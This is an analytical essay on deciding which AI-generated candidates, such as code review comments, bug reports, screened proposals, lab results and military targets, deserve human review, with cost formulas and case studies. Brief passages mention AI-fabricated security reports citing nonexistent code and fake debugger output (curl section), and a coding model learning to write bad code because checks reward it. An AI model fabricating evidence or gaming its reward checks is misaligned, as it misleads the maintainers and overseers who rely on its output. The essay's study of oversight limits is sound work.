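Engineers dismissed false positives quickly, partly because the team described the change in behaviour and asked whether it was expected, rather than sending them a failing test to debug. An engineer can often tell within seconds whether a condition that used to be true should now be false. The message also arrived soon after they had written the change, while they still remembered it. They had to look at the test only if the change in behaviour surprised them.

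Harder questions, such as whether a few elements of a large data structure should now be in a different order, can take orders of magnitude longer to answer. Becker and colleagues therefore give a candidate a higher score if it would be easy to dismiss, and say they can accept ten times as many false positives for each real bug when the question is simple. In effect, they set a separate threshold for each kind of question, based on how long it takes to answer.

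The few minutes don't include the team's own work. Two engineers, and later four, went through 600 code changes by hand to learn what false positives looked like, and a person decided whether to send each message. That is a lot of effort for eight bugs, though part of it was one-off work on the rules. The effect on trust is also untested at higher volumes. Forty-one messages over six weeks are unlikely to annoy anyone at a company of Meta's size, but an engineer who received five a day might start answering "expected" without thinking.

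### OpenAI's code reviewer, which asks for more work

OpenAI's automated code reviewer leaves comments on proposed code changes, so each comment is a candidate and the developer who reads it is the next gate. A comment typically asks for more than a yes or no. The developer has to work out whether the claim is true and then what to do about it. Let $p$ be the probability that a comment is right, $S$ the cost that it saves, $V$ the cost of checking it and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. Trębacz and colleagues want comments that make this expression as large as possible:

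$$pS - V - (1-p)F.$$

The first term is the saving from preventing a bug, weighted by the chance that the review comment is right. This saving is the benefit, $B$, in the threshold formulas. It can be close to zero even when the review comment is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook. If fixing the typo is worth two minutes and reading about it takes five, the reviewer should not mention it.

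The second term is the time the developer spends checking the comment. It isn't multiplied by a probability, because the developer has to check the comment before they know whether it is right. A correct comment can therefore be a net loss if it takes too long to confirm.

The last term is the damage from a wrong comment on top of the time spent checking it. The developer might believe the comment and "fix" code that was working, or might take the next comment less seriously. A comment is worth showing when the whole expression is above zero, that is, when

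$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}.$$

Suppose a real bug wastes 120 minutes, a false alarm wastes 20 and checking takes 10. The threshold is then about 0.21, close to the precision of Meta's messages. If checking takes an hour instead, the threshold rises to 0.57.

Some comments can take an hour to check. In a talk about the AI code reviewer, Trębacz described several occasions when she thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then spent an hour looking into it and found it was right. The experienced software engineers OpenAI hired to rate the comments also found it hard to tell whether they were correct, because the engineers hadn't written the code.

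Her experience also gives some reason to doubt Meta's figures. A developer who spends five minutes on a comment would have dismissed the ones that took Trębacz an hour to confirm. Some of the 33 messages that Meta's engineers did not confirm may have reported real bugs, although the engineers had a much simpler question to answer.

Trębacz and colleagues accepted "modestly reduced recall" in exchange for fewer false alarms in the version that developers see. They did this to maintain trust, because people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. If nobody reads the tool's output, its recall is zero in practice, however many bugs it finds.

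OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automated checks it uses while training models to write code. It sets these checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they often flag good code. The expression helps to explain why. In training, no developer reads the output, so the verification term nearly disappears and nobody can lose patience with the tool. A missed bug is more serious, because the model gets a reward for bad code and may learn to write more of it. The checks can also use extra information about the task, while the deployed reviewer has to infer the developer's intent from ambiguous code and incomplete specifications.

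False alarms in training still do harm, but of a different kind. If the checks keep penalising the same harmless habits, the model may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code to avoid the penalties. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the two kinds of review as separate tasks, because a single checker might do both badly.

Authors change the code in response to 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments. The rate is 46% for changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and 53% for changes written by people. These rates are only a rough guide to precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment if the bug is too minor to fix, or follow a wrong one because that is quicker than arguing with it. More than 80% of the reactions to comments are positive, but this counts only developers who chose to react.

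Meta's messages were easier to check, and they covered changes that it had already picked out as risky, where a real bug was likely to be expensive. The difference between 52.7% and 19.5% therefore doesn't show that OpenAI has the better gate. Costs also vary within a single company. Trębacz points out that different packages need different levels of scrutiny, so a team might want to hear about every possible problem in its payment system but only about certain bugs in a prototype.

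### Grant screening, where the false negative is worse

Both companies could tolerate missing some bugs, because other tests and reviewers might still find them. But when a funding agency screens research proposals, expert reviewers can later reject a weak proposal that gets through, while they never see a good one that was screened out.

In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) compared two automated screens on 959 proposals to a national funding programme in India. A committee had already selected 323 for expert review and rejected the rest. One screen searched for keywords that specialists had chosen to match the programme's aims. The other used a language model to judge whether each proposal's objectives fitted the programme, and also rejected any proposal containing phrases that marked it as out of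 scope.

| Screen | Good passed | Good stopped | Bad passed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 255 | 68 | 115 | 68.92% | 78.95% |
| Language model | 148 | 175 | 96 | 60.66% | 45.82% |

The language model stopped more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted. It passed 126 fewer proposals than the keyword screen, which would have saved the expert reviewers some reading, but 107 of those 126 were good. To prefer the language model, an agency would have to consider reading one bad proposal more than five times as harmful as losing a good one. Losing a good one is actually more harmful, because a bad proposal takes up only some of a reviewer's time, while a good proposal that the screen stops may have taken the applicant months and gets no proper assessment.

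Reviewers may complain about the bad proposals they have to read, but they never see the good ones that the screen rejected. An operator who adjusts the screen in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it stricter, even where rejecting good proposals does more harm than letting bad ones through.

The result is weaker evidence about language models in general. Nagarajappa and colleagues deliberately made the model's screen conservative, and they say a different model or prompt might do better. The keyword lists were specific to this programme, and the team didn't test them on another. The "good" proposals are those the committee selected for expert review, and some may have failed at that stage.

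Even the keyword screen rejected 68 good proposals, or about one in five, which is a lot when nobody can correct its mistakes. An agency could pass any proposal that either screen selects. In this study, that would have sent 464 proposals forward instead of 370, with recall of at least 79%. The agency could also use the screens only to decide which proposals a person reads first, so that a mistake would delay a good proposal without excluding it.

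### The A-Lab's materials, an error found after publication

In November 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, working with Google DeepMind, announced that a robotic laboratory had made dozens of new materials in 17 days. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the A-Lab chose recipes, mixed and heated powders, and tested the products without human help. The team claimed 41 new compounds from 58 attempts, a success rate of 71% (Chemistry World).

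The lab used an automated analysis of X-ray diffraction patterns to decide whether to accept each claimed compound. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Machine-learning models identified the likely ingredients of each sample, and software then adjusted a model of the expected crystal until its calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible. The lab counted an attempt as a success if the target made up more than half of the product.

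Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised doubts soon after publication. A few months later he and others published *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which went through the claimed materials one by one and concluded that none of them was new. Of 36 products that they counted as claimed successes, 35 had at least one of four problems:

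- In 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one very badly.
- In 8, the team had compared the measurements with a different structure from the one it had predicted.
- In 24, there was no evidence that the atoms were arranged in the predicted order, and a known compound had the same atoms in a disordered arrangement.
- In 3, the compound was correctly identified but other chemists had already reported it.

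Disorder was the most common problem, and it came from how the targets were chosen. The database of predicted materials contains only ordered structures, where each kind of atom has its own positions. In many real materials, two metals share the same positions at random. The database can therefore list an ordered version of a known material as new, and X-rays may barely distinguish the two versions when the metals scatter them similarly. According to Leeman and colleagues, five of the products were most likely disordered compounds that chemists had described in the 1980s.

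Leeman and colleagues also criticise the logic of the gate. It tested for evidence that the target was present, but a claim to have made a new material also requires ruling out known materials that would explain the same pattern. A reviewer who checks only whether the evidence fits the candidate will accept many bad candidates, because the evidence may fit something else just as well.

*Nature* published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski and colleagues on 19 January 2026, according to *Jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai* (2026), a Japanese book about automated scientific discovery. They say that by "novel" they meant new to the lab's prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes; the other four were inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The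 corrected success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%.

The correction largely settles the novelty question in the critics' favour, but the two sides still disagree about the chemistry. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces an ordered or partly disordered version of the target. They say that in all 36 cases the measured pattern can be fitted satisfactorily only if the target is included, and outside reviewers checked this reanalysis. The automated gate's precision was 90% by that standard, but zero if a good candidate must be a material new to science and Leeman and colleagues are right.

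The error took more than two years to correct, and outsiders did much of the work. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs to analyse them, and their paper is 29 pages long. The correction is still incomplete in places. The copy of the article on PubMed Central, a public archive of research papers, has the new figures in its abstract but the old claim of "41 novel compounds" in the summary just below.

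Errors of this kind can also accumulate inside the lab. The A-Lab keeps a database of the reactions it has observed and uses it to skip experiments whose results it can predict, which can cut the number of recipes to test by up to 80%. If the analysis misidentifies a product, the wrong entry could lead the lab to skip a recipe that would have worked. There is no report that this happened, but the possibility matters more as the lab speeds up. *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, in the July 2026 issue of Scientific American, puts the lab's pace at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher. The article also cites the 2023 paper as evidence that people still have to verify such results, so the error is still hurting the lab's credibility.

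No one was hurt, and a chemist who doubts a compound can try to make it again. A moderately strict threshold would be reasonable for choosing which products to study further, since a false positive wastes some laboratory time. Announcing a new material required a much stricter threshold. The A-Lab used the same automated analysis for both purposes. Hand analysis would have suited the announcement, but it covered only about 40 patterns.

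### Military targets, where nobody can undo the error

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to nominate people in Gaza as bombing targets. The reports relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence sources, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts. The sources said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how closely they matched the characteristics of militants, and that its list of potential targets at one point held as many as 37,000 people.

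Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) excerpts a +972 report in which one of its sources said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the person was male. He called the human role a "rubber stamp". The report says that early in the war, officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind the AI system's nominations or find out why it had made them.

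The army disputes this account. The Washington Times (2024) quoted it as saying that "information systems are merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". The army also said that its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and that it directs strikes only at military targets and military operatives. Nover writes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army's statement did not deny that Lavender exists.

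*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, finds the two accounts "at least partially consonant". In both, a machine sorts data and a person then decides, so the dispute is about what the person did. Both accounts could be accurate if the army's rules required an independent examination and some officers skipped it under pressure. We can't tell how often that happened from anonymous testimony by a few officers or from a statement of the rules.

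If the sources are right, the review was almost worthless as a check. Confirming that a target is male catches cases where the system has picked out a woman, but it misses men wrongly identified as militants, the error the reviewer most needed to catch. Spending longer on the same check would not have helped, because the reviewer needed separate evidence about who the person was.

The sources also said the army knew the system was only 90% accurate. If this means that 90% of the people on the list were militants, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 who were not. If it means that the system classified 90% of the whole population correctly, the share of wrong names could be much higher, because most people in Gaza are not militants. Neither reading gives the number of people wrongly killed, because the list is not a count of strikes.

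False positives do the most harm in lethal targeting. They can kill the person misidentified and anyone nearby, who have no say in the acceptance threshold. A death can't be reversed, whereas someone wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition match can at least contest the error and be released. The mistake may also never be discovered, because the person best placed to dispute the identification is dead. An operator could therefore use an acceptance check for months without learning how often it was wrong.

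In 2023 an Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at half an hour each, which is about 23 eight-hour days for 100 analysts. Half an hour may still be too little to establish who someone is, and an army at war may not have 100 analysts to spare. But a shortage of reviewers does not justify approving names faster. When a wrong acceptance does this much harm, the threshold calculation favours discarding any candidate that nobody has time to check properly, so an army that can carry out only 5,000 proper reviews should approve at most 5,000 names.

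## Reviewer time as a limited supply

The review band shows which candidates are worth a reviewer's time, but if reviewers can read only $K$ candidates a day and more than $K$ fall inside the band, the operator has to choose which ones they read.

### The price of a minute

The operator should rank candidates by how much each minute of review is worth, and work down the list until the day's capacity runs out. A perfect reviewer saves the smaller of the two expected losses, $pB$ from discarding and $(1-p)C$ from accepting. If the review takes $t$ minutes and costs $r$, each minute is worth

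$$\frac{\min\{pB,\ (1-p)C\} - r}{t}.$$

This can put a less likely candidate first. Suppose a real vulnerability is worth 600 minutes to a software project, and a minute of review costs one minute of wages (all figures in this example are invented). A report with a 60% chance of being real that takes four hours to check is worth 0.5 per minute. A report with a 30% chance that takes 20 minutes is worth 8 per minute, so the reviewer should read it first. (Nobody can fix a bug from an unread report, so the alternative to reading it is always to discard it.)

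The value per minute of the last candidate the reviewer gets to is the price of a minute, $\lambda$. Reading any other candidate uses up $t$ minutes at that price, so the operator should add $\lambda t$ to $r$. The review band becomes

$$\frac{r+\lambda t}{B} < p < 1 - \frac{r+\lambda t}{C}.$$

Suppose every report takes 30 minutes and the team can read five a day. Out of every ten reports, one has a 60% chance of being real, two have a 30% chance, three have 10% and four have 2%, so about 16% are real overall. If the team had unlimited time, the lower threshold would be 30/600, or 0.05, and the team would skip only the reports with a 2% chance. The table shows what happens as volume grows.

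| Reports a day | Added to the cost of each review | Lower threshold | Real bugs found a day | Real bugs left unread a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.10 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 150 | 0.30 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 60 | 330 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 6.5 |

At 60 reports a day, the team reads only the best ones and finds four times as many bugs as it did at five a day. But it leaves more than twice as many bugs in unread reports as it finds. At that volume, another minute of review brings in 11 minutes of value after wages, so the project should hire someone if it can.

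When reviewer time is scarce enough, some candidates are also no longer worth reviewing. For the unit test in the earlier example, the review band disappears once a review costs about 13. A review already costs 5, so if scarcity adds more than about 8, the developer should accept tests above 0.33 and discard the rest without review.

Few developers seem to use AI to rank their reviews. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 13% of survey respondents used AI to decide which pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging) deserved their attention. Reviewers who don't rank candidates still have to ration their time. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), the security vendor ProjectDiscovery found that nearly half of security teams at organisations with 5,000 or more employees close or deprioritise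 findings without fully verifying them because they lack time.

The same reasoning applies within a single candidate, because a reviewer doesn't have to check every part of it. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) splits the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and has a language model score each one. Under a simple linear model, the value of asking a person about an aspect is how much human judgements vary in ways the AI's scores don't predict, multiplied by how strongly that variation affects the final score. A person therefore adds little when the AI scores every paper too high by the same amount, since the operator can subtract the bias, but much more when the AI gives nearly every paper the same score.

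Tan and colleagues found that, on up to 3,408 conference submissions, scores on three aspects predicted the average reviewer score about as well as scores on all ten. No reviewer was asked only three questions, because a language model extracted the "human" scores from existing reviews. Tan and colleagues say this probably makes their error figures too low.

### Why a backlog grows so suddenly

A team that can read ten reports a day can still fall behind when fewer than ten arrive on average, because reports come in bursts and some take much longer than others. The excess from a busy day stays in the queue, and reviewers can't clear it with time left over from earlier quiet days.

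In the standard model of a review queue, reports arrive at random, review times vary randomly, and the average number of reports on hand is $u/(1-u)$, where $u$ is arrivals divided by capacity. If reviewers can handle ten reports a day and five arrive, about one is on hand on average, and each is finished about five hours after it arrives. At nine arrivals a day, the averages rise to nine reports and one day. At 9.9, they rise to 99 reports and ten days, so a 10% increase in volume makes the backlog eleven times as long. At 11, the backlog grows by an average of one report a day without limit.

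If the team always reads the best report first, it may never get to the weakest ones. It would be better to reject these at once, so that the sender can improve the report or take it elsewhere.

### curl, where better reports made more work

curl is an open-source program and library for transferring data over networks. Its founder, Stenberg, in *The pressure*, says it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. From April 2019 the project paid rewards for security reports, and over the years it spent more than $100,000 on 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Before 2025, somewhat more than 15% of reports turned out to be real.

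In 2025 that share fell below 5%, as people sent in reports that AI had made up or embellished. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one such report from May 2025, which included a proof of concept and debugger output. The function cited as the cause did not exist in curl, and the output was fake.

Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report to curl's seven-person security team occupied three or four members for 30 minutes to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, and some members might have only three hours a week for curl. When 15% of reports are real, the team reads about seven for each real vulnerability, which takes 10 to 80 hours. At 5%, it reads 20, which takes 30 to 240 hours.

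Stenberg (2025) notes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that the curl project was receiving three or four reports a week by September 2025. In January 2026, seven arrived within sixteen hours. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that some described real bugs but none was a vulnerability. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of that month. It also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a security-reporting platform, to GitHub, but moved back on 1 March because GitHub's tools didn't suit the team.

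The quality of the reports then recovered. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the confirmed share at 15–16%, as high as before the slop, and said that more of the remaining reports described genuine bugs. But reports were arriving at roughly twice the 2025 rate, and by late May there was more than one a day. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on them, and his wife was worried about his hours.

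Higher precision therefore did not end the overload. The team had to read about seven reports per vulnerability instead of 20, but it had twice as many reports to read and more real vulnerabilities to deal with. At 3.5 reports a week and 5% confirmed, the team would find one vulnerability about every six weeks. At seven a week and 15.5%, it would find about one a week. For each one, someone has to write a patch, work out when the bug was introduced, write a public advisory and correspond with the person who reported it. If assessing a report took 5 hours and a confirmed vulnerability took another 20 (again invented figures), the weekly workload would rise from 21 hours to 57.

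Reviewing better reports wastes much less time, since every confirmed report leads to a fix. But it also makes each minute of review more valuable, so other work has to be worth more to justify the team's time. Stenberg says security reports take priority over everything else in the project.

curl can't simply raise its threshold by ignoring the least serious reports. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says the team discussed dismissing everything of low severity. But the CVE program, which assigns public identifiers to vulnerabilities, has an appeals process. If curl refuses to assign one to a real vulnerability, another organisation will. The most he can do is to reject more of the claims that describe no real harm to users, such as bugs that appear only when a program combines curl's options in a way no one is likely to use.

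The pressure continued through the autumn. In October the project published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release, and a member of the security team stepped down (Stenberg, *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*). About ten new reports a day arrived the following week. In the whole week to 21 November only eight arrived, and none was a confirmed vulnerability (Stenberg, *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*). One calm week is weak evidence about the trend, because the reports have always come in bursts.

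### Project Glasswing, where the queue moved downstream

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding security flaws with its model Claude Mythos Preview. The programme's figures for open-source software show how speeding up one gate can overload the next. The May column combines two sets of figures that Anthropic published on the same day, and the November column comes from the tally described earlier.

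| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |

(The 1,752 were all candidates that the model had rated high or critical, while the 6,376 include every severity.)

In May, Anthropic called human triage the "rate limiting step". But 1,129 of the 1,596 reports (71%) had skipped that step at maintainers' request. Several other maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed vulnerabilities.

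Between May and November, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day and learned of about three patches a day. Reports without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Hiring more people to confirm findings would have made this queue longer.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches in May: most reports were still within its 90-day disclosure window, some fixes come without a public advisory and are easy to miss, and maintainers were overloaded. The window cannot explain why so many of those reports still had no known patch in November, more than five months later. Even if all 629 patches in November were for bugs Anthropic had reported by May, about 970 of the original 1,596 reports would remain. Some of these were probably false positives or duplicates that needed no patch, especially as most of the reports had been sent without human review.

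In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) finds it strange that so few of the bugs have been fixed, and writes: "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand." Overloaded volunteers would be expected to patch slowly, so the delay isn't much evidence of a problem with the findings. His complaint that Anthropic withholds the details is stronger. Anthropic doesn't name the project or the type of bug until there is a fix, which protects users from attackers but also prevents outsiders from checking most of the claims.

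Garrity compared Anthropic's own figures and found 421 patched findings on the dashboard but 202 fixed ones in the ledger. He also found 18 that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. This is a drawback of the backlog, because a finding can lose its value while it waits for a reviewer.

The sample may also be unrepresentative. The 90.6% confirmation rate comes from 1,752 of the 6,202 candidates that the model had rated high or critical, so it doesn't cover the other 16,817. Anthropic's update doesn't explain how reviewers chose the 1,752. If they began with the most promising, as the ranking rule recommends, the rest are probably worse. Anthropic nevertheless applied the sample's rates to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. Reviewing a random 300 of the remaining 4,450 would have given a rate for them accurate to about five percentage points. The later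 confirmation rate of 94.2%, across all severities, makes a steep drop in quality less likely, although reviewers had still seen only a sixth of all candidates.

curl offers a small independent check. Garrity cites an early scan of curl in which five reported findings came down to one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false positives. In November Anthropic's scanner sent curl another 45 findings. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, counted five confirmed vulnerabilities at that point and called almost all the rest "just bugs". The scanner's precision was therefore about 11% for vulnerabilities but very high for bugs of any kind. Both are useful to curl, but only a vulnerability needs an advisory and an urgent fix.

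### A company that ran short of reviewers

Companies can face the same shortage even though they pay their reviewers. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

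The company roughly reached its goal in the tenth month. Compared with early 2025, the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The company filled the gap mainly with automated review:

- The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.
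- The share where a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%.

Reviewers wrote as many careful reviews as before, with the median reviewer commenting on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Because the total number of pull requests and the share that no person reviewed had both tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, assuming both increases are measured from the same baseline.

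The company lowered the upper threshold of the review band and accepted more changes without human review. That is the right response when reviewer time becomes scarcer, provided the changes that skip review are safe. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review and tracking which code people no longer look at.

The study found no sudden fall in quality. The company merged 85% of pull requests by the end, compared with 91% before, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. But these measures miss security flaws, outages and code that is hard to maintain, and some of that damage would take longer to appear than the study lasted. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and put no limits on developers' use of the tools.

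Reviewers seem to be paying less attention elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers a wider group of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell for both AI-written and other changes. AI-written changes were a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The gap may therefore have more to do with who submits the changes than with whether AI wrote them.

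### Making proposers bear more of the cost

People send a report when they expect to gain from it, regardless of how much of the reviewer's time it takes. If a report costs $c$ to produce and earns a reward $R$ if it is real, the reporter gains on average when $p > c/R$, where $p$ is the probability that it is real. curl used to pay $500 for a low-severity vulnerability. If researching one took $200 of work, a reporter needed more than a 40% chance of being right. If a chatbot reduces that to $5, anything above a 1% chance is enough. Most remedies try to raise the reporter's threshold back towards the reviewer's, but each also keeps out some people whose reports would have been worth reading.

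Removing the reward takes away the incentive to submit doubtful reports in the hope of being paid. It also drives away professional researchers who need to be paid, a loss that Stenberg thought curl might have to accept. It is hard to say how well this worked at curl, because AI models improved at about the same time and the project changed platforms twice, but it didn't keep the number of reports down for long. Brockmeier reports that an audience member at Stenberg's talk had a project that had never offered rewards and had still seen security reports increase by 600%.

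A project could instead charge a fee. One reader of Brockmeier's article suggests charging $10 per report and paying $20 for each real one. A reporter would then break even at a 50% chance of being right, not counting the work. At curl's recent confirmation rate of about 15%, a reporter would lose an average of $7 per report. The fee would therefore stop many reports that curl wants and exclude anyone who can't easily make an international payment. Stenberg also expects refunds and disputes to create more work.

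Reputation systems take less effort to run. HackerOne lowers a user's score when a project rejects their report, but the people who send the worst reports can open new accounts. A project could prevent this by accepting reports only from established users, but that would exclude every newcomer, and the project could lose future regular contributors. In 2026 curl merged code from more than 200 people, a record, and five of that year's newcomers have already made ten or more contributions each.

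Another approach is to require evidence, such as a test that triggers the bug or a patch that fixes it. The reviewer can run the test instead of reading pages of argument, which reduces $t$. This requirement excludes users who notice a real problem but can't program well enough to reproduce it, and it makes bugs that depend on rare timing harder to report. The project also has to run the evidence itself, because the fake debugger output would have satisfied a rule that only required reporters to attach evidence.

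However, bug reproductions are no longer scarce. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that searched the Linux kernel for ten days in October, found 2,300 candidate bugs and reproduced 1,700 of them, or 170 a day. Patches are becoming common too. In January, Stenberg said that pull requests were not a problem for curl because about 200 automated jobs check them before anyone has to look. By October, the number of AI-assisted pull requests had risen steeply, and their quality was uneven.

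curl responded by letting each contributor have only two pull requests open at once, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. This makes people finish one change before they start another, but it slows down the most productive contributors as much as the careless ones. curl's disclosure policy also asks people to explain issues briefly in their own voice instead of pasting in long AI-generated text. That saves reading time, though it is harder to follow for someone who relies on AI to write in English.

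The bluntest limit is to stop accepting reports. Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that curl would do this from 1 July to 3 August 2026, except for customers with paid support contracts. At one report a day and a 15% confirmation rate, about five real vulnerabilities would have waited. The break gave the maintainers some rest, but anyone who found a bug in July could still report it in August.

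All these measures work best when most candidates are bad. When many are good, as at curl since the spring, limiting submissions mostly delays fixes, and the project needs more people to do the work. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg admits that each report takes as much work as before, and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit a bug before users have the fix. He accepts this risk only for the less serious vulnerabilities.

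New helpers also take up reviewer time at first. Stenberg now spends more of his week reviewing their pull requests, which he considers worthwhile because it expands the team. Paying experienced developers would add capacity sooner, and he has asked companies that use curl to fund them through support contracts, though he doesn't expect many to do so.

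## How reviewers' accuracy falls with volume and rarity

The arithmetic of queues treated a reviewer as equally accurate on the first candidate of the day and the last, whether bad candidates were common or rare. Three effects make real reviewers less reliable than that:

- In the vigilance decline, people notice fewer signals the longer they watch for them.
- In the rarity effect, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are fresh.
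- In alert overriding, people stop reading warnings because most of the earlier ones were useless.

Most of the research is about people looking for something dangerous, such as a submarine or a tumour. A "miss" in these studies therefore corresponds to a reviewer accepting a bad candidate, and a "false alarm" to a reviewer rejecting a good one.

### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist N. H. Mackworth to find out why. In his Clock Test, a pointer moved in steps around a clock-like display, and observers had to report an occasional double step. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about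 10% in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Many later experiments found the same pattern. The decline is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

People are less likely to detect a signal, and slower to detect it, when harmless events come faster, even if signals make up the same share of events. If this carries over to AI review, reviewers will judge an agent's actions less reliably when it asks for approval twice as often, even if each action is no more dangerous.

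A person can miss more signals because they have become worse at telling signals from harmless events (a loss of sensitivity), or because they now want more evidence before they report one (a shift in criterion). These causes have different remedies, and psychologists have argued about them for sixty years. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes how the consensus has moved. By the late 1970s, most experiments showed a shift in criterion, and only some showed a loss of sensitivity. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies found lower sensitivity in the great majority of conditions. Critics have since challenged that result, partly because observers in many of these studies gave very few false alarms, which makes sensitivity hard to estimate.

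Klein and Feltmate also discuss the simpler explanation that people look away or think about something else. Someone who does this for five minutes reports nothing during that time, so in the data they seem both less sensitive and more reluctant to report. Telling reviewers to be careful doesn't fix this. Mackworth urged his observers to be especially attentive, and it had no effect.

Signals in these experiments were briefer than in most review of AI output. The double step in the Clock Test was over in a moment, whereas a proposed command stays on the screen until somebody answers. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline over time when the signal stays visible. Some experiments with complicated displays, which had between 6 and 36 places to watch, also found little or no decline over several hours, though people missed many signals throughout.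 The vigilance decline is well established for radar screens, but it is a weaker basis for predicting how well someone will review their fortieth pull request.

### Why people miss rare things

The rarity effect applies to targets that stay in view. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the percentage of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a review of work by Wolfe's group, gives the lower percentage as 2%.) False alarms became less common.

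Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's routine breast screening over nine months. Only three or four of every thousand women screened in North America have cancer, and the extra cases barely changed how rare it was. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases were cancers. They missed 12% of the cancers in that session, compared with 30% missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in more than rarity, since the later session took place in a laboratory and no patient's treatment depended on it. If anything, one would expect people to be more careful in the clinic.

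The rarity of each kind of target also affects accuracy. In an airport-screening game with 78 illegal items, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). Some of this gap may come from lack of practice with the rare items. Even so, a reviewer who reliably stops an agent from deleting files may miss a rarer action, such as uploading a password.

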